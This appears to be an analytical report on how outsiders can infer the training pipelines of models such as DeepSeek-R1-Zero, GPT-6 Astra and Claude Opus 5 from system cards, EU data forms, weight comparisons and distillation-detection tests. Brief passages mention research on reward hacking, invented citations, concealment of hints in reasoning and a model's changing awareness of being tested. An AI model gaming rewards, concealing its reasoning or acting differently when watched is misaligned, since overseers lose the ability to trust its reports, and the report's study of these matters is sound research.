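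Research papers by a laboratory's staff are another source. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking using programming environments from Anthropic's production training, so Anthropic has trained production models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Such papers are usually weaker evidence about a particular product than its system card, because they describe experiments, often on unreleased models, and the methods may change before the next model comes out.

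### What the EU form adds

The EU's public summary of training content asks a company where its data came from. It has fields for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and anything else, followed by questions about copyright and illegal content. No field asks about training stages, their order or the source of the reward. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's form for Opus 5 can be compared line by line:

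| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Data for reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Prompts and preference data |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6; specialised internal and third-party models | Language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, including unreleased Anthropic models |
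| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions where users allow it |
| Data made or supplied by people at work | Tasks created by OpenAI, vendors and experienced professionals | Data from employees' use of internal models |

Some of these answers are less informative than they seem. The highest category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would also include DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 14.8 trillion. The companies also seem to read one question differently. OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained on interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other services, under which it lists ChatGPT and Codex, so its first answer alone would give the wrong impression of its practice. Anthropic answers "yes" to both.

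The entry on synthetic data is the most relevant to the pipeline. OpenAI writes that specialised models may generate examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Laboratories use these kinds of examples in SFT. But such examples also appear in mid-training, as in the experiments by Liu, Neubig and Xiong, and a generated problem could serve as a prompt for reinforcement learning. The form sorts data by origin, so it doesn't show in which of these stages OpenAI used the examples.

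OpenAI's crawler collected pages until about May 2026, but some of Astra's training data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. The later data must have come from another source, such as users, vendors or other models. Its closeness to the release would be consistent with use in post-training, but the form doesn't link it to any stage.

OpenAI also states that its information on the types and quantities of data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". In November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a later release of the same model, the September form covers it too, and a change in Astra's post-training might never appear in a new form.

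AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave Anthropic's form 85.19 for transparency and 76.32 for usefulness. But the form's general information section, which contains the phrase about preference data, scored 48.48 for clarity. These scores measure how well the company completed the form. A company could score well without revealing anything about the order of its training stages, because the form has no question about it.

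Other legal documents focus on risk. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has also signed. Anthropic says the framework records its protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risks. Such a record can show how a company decides whether a model is safe to release, but not necessarily how it trained the model.

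The documents for the two models name these stages and signals:

| Document | Training named | Source of reward | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra card, training section | Reinforcement learning | None named | Whether SFT came first; what earned a reward |
| GPT-6 Astra card, safety chapters | Pretraining; post-training; adversarial training; reinforcement learning | "Grading", not explained | Who or what grades; how the model learns from attacks |
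| GPT-6 Astra, EU form | No stages | None named | Which stage used the synthetic examples |
| Claude Opus 5 card, opening chapter | Pretraining; "post-training and fine-tuning" | Crowd workers' preferences, not tied to a reward | Whether fine-tuning means SFT; the role of AI feedback |
| Claude Opus 5 card, training review | Reinforcement learning in thousands of environments | Rewards mentioned, source not named | How Anthropic scored each kind of task |
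| Claude Opus 5, EU form | Reinforcement learning | Preference data | Whether people or models expressed the preferences |

### Reasons for withholding the details

Anthropic gives its reasons for withholding information in a prompt reproduced in the Opus 5 card. The company had asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions and look for misrepresentations or important omissions. In the prompt, Anthropic said it didn't want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't support, but otherwise preferred to be as transparent as possible.

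Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortcomings. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text. The review is a useful check on the alignment chapter, but the reviewer was the company's own model, and nobody asked it whether the training section left out too much.

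Of the three reasons, competition best explains why the laboratories are silent about their pipelines. Describing a pipeline could save a rival some expensive experiments. Laboratories still disagree, for example, about whether to merge specialists by distillation or finish with a mixed run, and would learn something from knowing which method the strongest models used. The other two reasons are weaker, because a statement that SFT came before reinforcement learning would hardly help anyone misuse a model, and a laboratory can easily substantiate what it did.

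OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, gives a separate reason for protecting its models' exact reasoning traces. It treats the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs as a safety and national security issue. The concern is realistic, given how few of R1's solutions it took to train a strong Qwen model. But this is a reason to hide the traces, not the list of training stages, because a rival can't fine-tune a model on that list.

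Critics have noticed how little the companies disclose. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic discloses some information about its data and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, more sympathetically, objects to the omission of some test results from the Opus 4.5 card but accepts that Anthropic had its reasons.

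A stronger objection is that DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi have already published whole training recipes, so the general methods are no longer secret. A closed laboratory could name its stages and the kinds of reward it used while keeping its data, environments and settings private. Rivals would still learn something, but much less than they do from the open reports. Outsiders could then compare changes in behaviour with changes in training, for example when a new model starts to guess more often.

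Such a list wouldn't always reveal why a model's behavior changed. Opus 5 voiced suspicions less often than several earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic, which has full access to the training records, writes that the origins of this change are unclear.

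## How can an outsider judge which pipeline a model used?

For an open model with a detailed report, an outsider may need only an hour of reading to find out how the developer trained it. For a closed model, the outsider has to combine a few sentences from the developer with knowledge of how laboratories train similar models. The same procedure works for both:

1. Write down the exact model and version, and decide which claim to check. "No SFT at all", "no SFT on reasoning traces" and "no human labels" need different evidence.
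2. Estimate how common the training stage is among similar models, before looking at anything about this one.
3. Find the developer's own description, and check whether it is about this model, a whole family of models or an experiment.
4. If the weights are public, test whether they fit the description.
5. Treat the model's behaviour only as a reason to look further.
6. State a confidence, and name the document or test that would change it.

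The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report with stages and ablations | The order of the stages, the source of each reward, what a stage contributed | Developers simplify and make mistakes; second-hand summaries drop stages |
| Released intermediate checkpoints | What changed between two stages | A checkpoint may belong to a research branch, not to the product's ancestry |
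| Training code and data | That the recipe exists and works for others | The developer may have used other settings or more data for the product |
| System card | That the developer used a method it names | The wording may cover a whole model family and leave out stages |
| Staff remarks | Which ideas a laboratory pursued, and when | They are often about research projects |
| Weights | Whether training changed many weights or few; whether two models share an ancestor | Different methods can leave the same trace |
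| Behaviour | That the model picked up a habit somewhere | Pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning can all produce the same habit |

Weights rank low as evidence because they rarely identify a method by themselves. But outsiders can use them to check the documents without relying on the developer's honesty or memory.

### Reports, checkpoints and code

A report is most useful when it states which training stages the developer skipped. *DeepSeek-R1* does this for R1-Zero: "we bypass the conventional supervised fine-tuning (SFT) phase before RL training". Most documents list only what a laboratory did, so the reader has to guess whether the list is complete.

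Even a good report needs checking. DeepSeek, for example, gave conflicting problem counts for R1-Zero. Second-hand summaries are even riskier. One summary of R1 contained an error, and one of Nemotron 3 Ultra left out a stage.

Intermediate checkpoints let outsiders measure the effect of a training stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether post-training makes models invent references. Its main tests use Tülu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at one, because the Allen Institute released a version of each from every stage. The study records the exact revision of every checkpoint, which guards against a developer replacing a file without changing its name. *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* similarly uses four public checkpoints of Olmo 3 to trace how the model treats hints in a question. Closed models can't be studied this way because their developers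 offer no base version for comparison. If two closed models differ, the cause could be post-training or any other difference between them.

Published code and data rank slightly lower as evidence, because running a published recipe proves that it works, but not that the developer used those settings for the product.

### System cards and staff remarks

A system card is good evidence for the methods it names but poor evidence about any others, as the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 illustrate. Launch pages are even vaguer. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Alignment is a goal that a laboratory can pursue through SFT, reinforcement learning or the choice of pretraining text, so the quoted terms aren't a list of training stages.

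Staff remarks can show when a lab was working on an idea, but they may not show which pipeline a later model used. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist recalls first-hand that a research project called RLSlow produced the company's first convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought" (Pachocki, 2026). "Pretrained" can mean a base model, but people also use the word for models that have been fine-tuned, so the remark doesn't establish that OpenAI ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model. It also doesn't settle how Astra was trained, because the project began three years before Astra's release.

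Outside experts can help with the second step, estimating what is usual. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert says post-training in industry has "a shocking number of stages" and considers both SFT and reinforcement learning "impossible to get around right now". Lambert also says that bigger models tend to need less SFT data, so a frontier model may still have an SFT stage, but a small one.

### Comparing the base and final weights

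Anyone who has both the base and final versions of a model can count how many of its billions of weights changed during training.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of public models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero have 86.0% of their weights in common. This also confirms that R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, because two separately trained models would not have so many identical weights in the same positions.

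The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. Most of these models store weights in BF16, a format in which the next number after 0.001 is only about 0.000008 away, so a small weight can change and still count as unchanged. With a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share for one model fell from 89% to 59%.

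Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found lower figures for reinforcement learning, from 36% to 92%. SFT ranged from 0.6% to 18.8%. Three of their comparisons involve the same base model or a descendant of it:

| Starting point | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The model produced by that SFT | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% |
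| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning directly | 79.9% |

An outsider with only the base and final models could probably tell the two routes apart. After SFT has changed 99.4% of the weights, later reinforcement learning won't restore many of them, so the total change from base to final looks dense. To tell whether any reinforcement learning followed the SFT, the outsider would also need the checkpoint in between.

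### Why reinforcement learning changes so few weights

Rounding is part of the explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a signal to change at every step, yet about 99% are unchanged afterwards in BF16. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its stored value, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning steps are usually much smaller, around 0.000003 in their experiments, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change that weight's stored value. Training software normally adds up these steps in a more precise copy of the weights, but many of them cancel out.

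DeepSeek used the same learning rate, 0.000003, for R1-Zero. Labs generally use higher rates for SFT because it tolerates them better. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, reinforcement learning became unstable above about 0.000005.

This means that other training choices can change the test's result. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity also disappears when training uses the more precise FP32 format throughout. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the number of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, and in Zhu and colleagues' data the long ProRL runs left only 36% to 38% of weights unchanged. So if most weights have changed, SFT is only one of several possible causes.

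Rounding doesn't explain everything. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the training text mattered most:

| Training | Source of the text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on rejection-sampled answers | The model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Several rounds of the same | The model's own correct answers | 69.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | Other writers or models | 6.8% |
| DPO without SFT on similar text first | Text unlike the model's own | 7.7% |
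| DPO after SFT on similar text | Text close to the model's own | 81.4% |

The KL penalty hardly mattered. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

The count is therefore a better guide to whose text a model learned from than to whether the developer used SFT or reinforcement learning. It would miss an SFT stage that used the model's own filtered answers. By the rounding argument, it might also miss a short SFT stage at a very low learning rate. On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own text, so its count should resemble that of reinforcement learning, though neither Mukherjee's nor Zhu's team tested this.

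An outsider can learn little about the pipeline from which weights changed, because the pattern reflects the starting model. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap was just as far above chance when they changed the training data instead. Zhu and colleagues also found that the changes fall in similar places whatever the data or algorithm.

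For SFT, the direction of the weight changes may carry more information. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that estimates from the weights alone how far fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests. It worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study leaves reinforcement learning and multi-stage pipelines, the cases that matter most here, to future work.

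### Chat templates in a supposed base model

Developers sometimes release a "base model" that they have already trained on many conversations. One way to check for this is through the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every post-training stage relies on this formatting.

The tester gives the supposed base model a question laid out in the template and checks the probability of the marker that should come next. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and all are equally likely, each has a log-probability of about −11.9. If the marker's log-probability is instead −0.1, a probability of about 90%, the model's training data almost certainly included the template many times.

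*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a simpler version of the test. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat template, so the researchers had to ask questions in plain text. This suggests the model had not been through SFT in that format.

A model that fails the template test may still have had SFT in a different format. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero, for example, consists mostly of ordinary words. A model that knows the template may have learned it during mid-training, which Lambert says is now "almost indistinguishable in some ways" from SFT, since both introduce the model to reasoning. The test can show that a base model isn't a clean starting point, but not which stage changed it.

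### Detecting distillation from another model

Labs usually distil another company's model by running SFT on its answers, so if an outsider can identify a teacher model, that is evidence that the lab used SFT, or at least mid-trained on the teacher's text.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher they collect answers and compute

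score = (earlier model's loss on the answers) − (student's loss on the answers)

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.80 under the earlier model and 0.50 under the student, while teacher B's have 0.55 and 0.40. The student finds B's answers easier, but it has improved more on A's, by 0.30 against 0.15. The method picks A. A comparison of the student's losses alone would have picked B, perhaps only because B writes more predictable text.

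The team trained 19 student models on answers from three known teacher models, and the method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models trained on its outputs. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to make the teacher recognisable.

These results assume that the true teacher is on the list. Deciding whether a model has been distilled at all is much harder:

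| Test | Correct yes/no decisions |
|---|---|
| New student, teacher already used to set the threshold | 82.9% |
| New student of R1, threshold set on other students of R1 | 92.9% |
| New teacher | 60.5% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With a new teacher, the method is only a little better than guessing. A stricter rule that also required statistical significance on two sets of questions detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B.

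The method's accuracy in naming the teacher fell to zero when the testers had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Closed laboratories often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method is weakest for the teachers that people most want to test for. An unusual prompt format during distillation cut accuracy to 50%, and showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's style restored it to 75%. The method also needs a suitable earlier model. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the closest model the team could find among the company's releases was GPT-2 XL from 2019, and they call the result highly uncertain.

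Their test of DeepSeek-R1 ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. They rightly treat this result as preliminary. The earlier model in the comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, so the score covers everything DeepSeek did afterwards, including pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages that contained some answers by OpenAI's models. Ordinary web crawling could therefore produce at least part of the signal, even without deliberate distillation. One of the study's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

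A watermark makes detection easier. The teacher's owner slightly biases the teacher's word choices in a way that software can recognise, and a student that learns from the text picks up the bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 distilled models. At a threshold that should wrongly flag one unrelated model in 1,000, its method detected 45% of them, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. At a threshold of one in 20, it detected 96% to 100%, depending on the teacher, but that threshold would also wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated models. The test needs a watermarked teacher, so it is most useful to the teacher's owner.

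Finding which examples a student model learned from is a separate problem. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that existing methods fail at this and proposes a new score based on the probabilities of the tokens the student writes. Such a method could eventually show which questions a developer put into its SFT data.

### Why style, names and "wait" prove little

A model that says "wait" and corrects itself could have come from any of the pipelines in question, though people often infer a model's history from the way it writes. R1-Zero learned this habit through reinforcement learning, but the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned their reasoning style entirely through SFT. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote such phrases before any reinforcement learning.

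A model's statements about its maker are also weak evidence of how it was trained. Developers write these answers into the training data; R1's fine-tuning set, for example, included questions about the model itself. If a model names the wrong company, its developer may have distilled that company's model, or its training data may have included web pages containing chatbot conversations.

Such contamination also makes a neutral comparison hard to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's old davinci-002 as its main base model because newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on other models' outputs. It compares davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout.

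Even refusals can appear without safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* examines several base models that decline harmful requests. Readers objected that the pretraining data for some of these models may have included synthetic conversations, and the post's author replied with a test of Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public text collection called the Pile. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and all of them with a system prompt written for a chat assistant. Because the prompt can change the refusal rate this much, the rate is weak evidence of how a model was trained.

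How often a model shows a behavior can be more informative. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the base model used the word "experience" in 15% of its answers to introspective questions, and the instruction-tuned version used it in 35%, so post-training had strengthened an existing tendency. But an outsider needs the base model to make this comparison, and anyone who has the base model can use the better tests above.

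### What silence is worth

Suppose a system card doesn't mention SFT. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much that should matter, since nobody has measured them. Of 100 similar models, 90 had an SFT stage. Half of their cards leave it out, which makes 45. The other ten models had no SFT, so none of their cards mentions it as part of the training. That gives 55 cards without SFT, and 45 of them belong to models that had it:

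P(SFT | not mentioned) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.82

The omission lowers the estimate only from 90% to about 82%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Similar models with SFT | Their cards that omit it | Models without SFT whose cards are silent | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 100% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
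| 90% | 50% | 30% | 94% |

The third row resembles a long technical report that goes through the stages one by one. Developers rarely forget a stage in such a document, so an omission is strong evidence that the stage was not used. A model card with one page on training is closer to the first two rows.

The last row accounts for laboratories that would advertise skipping SFT. DeepSeek, for example, put "pure reinforcement learning" in the abstract of its paper. If 70% of laboratories that skipped SFT announced it, a model card that doesn't mention SFT would slightly raise the probability that the model was trained with it.

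How to interpret a report's silence about a technique therefore depends on what is usual in the field. Lambert notes that Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 never mentions a KL penalty in its reinforcement learning, and takes this as a "quiet omission" of the penalty. That is reasonable, because many laboratories have dropped the penalty, and Z.ai says it removed it for GLM-5. Silence about SFT, however, probably means that the model did use it. All the released models compared earlier used SFT somewhere in their pipelines, and *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes it at the start of NVIDIA's older Llama Nemotron recipe. Those are all open models, though, and closed laboratories may work differently.

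### Verdicts on four models

The percentages below are judgements, not the output of a formula.

| Model | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No SFT between the base model and reinforcement learning | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SFT and then GRPO for each specialist, then on-policy distillation into one model | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The released model also went through SFT itself | 80% |
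| GPT-6 Astra | Reinforcement learning | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SFT somewhere in post-training | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reinforcement learning that used preference data | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | SFT somewhere in post-training | 93% |

**DeepSeek-R1-Zero.** DeepSeek says it skipped SFT, and the weights are consistent with that. The 86% figure comes from the lenient count, but even if a stricter count lowered it by 30 points, the largest drop Mukherjee and colleagues found for any model, it would still be far above the range for ordinary SFT. The main remaining doubt is that DeepSeek may have concealed a short or unusual SFT stage that left no clear trace. This conclusion doesn't cover the worked solutions in the base model's pretraining text.

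**DeepSeek-V4-Pro.** *DeepSeek-V4* lists the stages in order, and the only real uncertainty is whether the final student had its own SFT before distillation. In its overview, DeepSeek describes SFT as part of training the specialists and distillation as the way the student learns from them. The student probably did have its own SFT first, because on-policy distillation works best when student and teachers start close together. Comparing weights would be harder than for R1-Zero because DeepSeek trained many of V4-Pro's weights to work in a four-bit format during post-training, and such coarse rounding could hide or create differences.

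**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI confirms in the system card that it used reinforcement learning. The figure for SFT is based mainly on what other laboratories do, with some support from OpenAI's EU form, which mentions synthetic examples for following instructions and reasoning. There is too little evidence to say whether SFT on reasoning traces came before the main reinforcement learning run. OpenAI could settle this by naming the checkpoint that run started from.

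For **Claude Opus 5**, Anthropic explicitly states in its EU form that it used preference data in reinforcement learning. The evidence for SFT is slightly stronger than for Astra, because Anthropic mentions "fine-tuning" in addition to post-training and made SFT a central part of its published constitutional method. Anthropic very likely used checkable rewards too, given the puzzles and programming tasks in its training review. It is less certain that the preferences came from people.

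### Common errors

Many people read "trained with reinforcement learning" as "trained without SFT". InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3 all had both.

The opposite error is to read "fine-tuning" as meaning only SFT. The title of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper uses "finetune" to describe reinforcement learning, and the paper's main example of a model trained without SFT is R1-Zero.

Readers can easily mistake research branches for products. DeepSeek described R1-Zero and R1 in one paper, so readers often think R1 skipped SFT, when only R1-Zero did. They can make the same mistake with Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch and OpenAI's RLSlow project.

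Training recipes also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek and Moonshot each changed theirs between models within about half a year. DeepSeek described V4 models that it calls a preview, so even a later V4 release could have a different pipeline.
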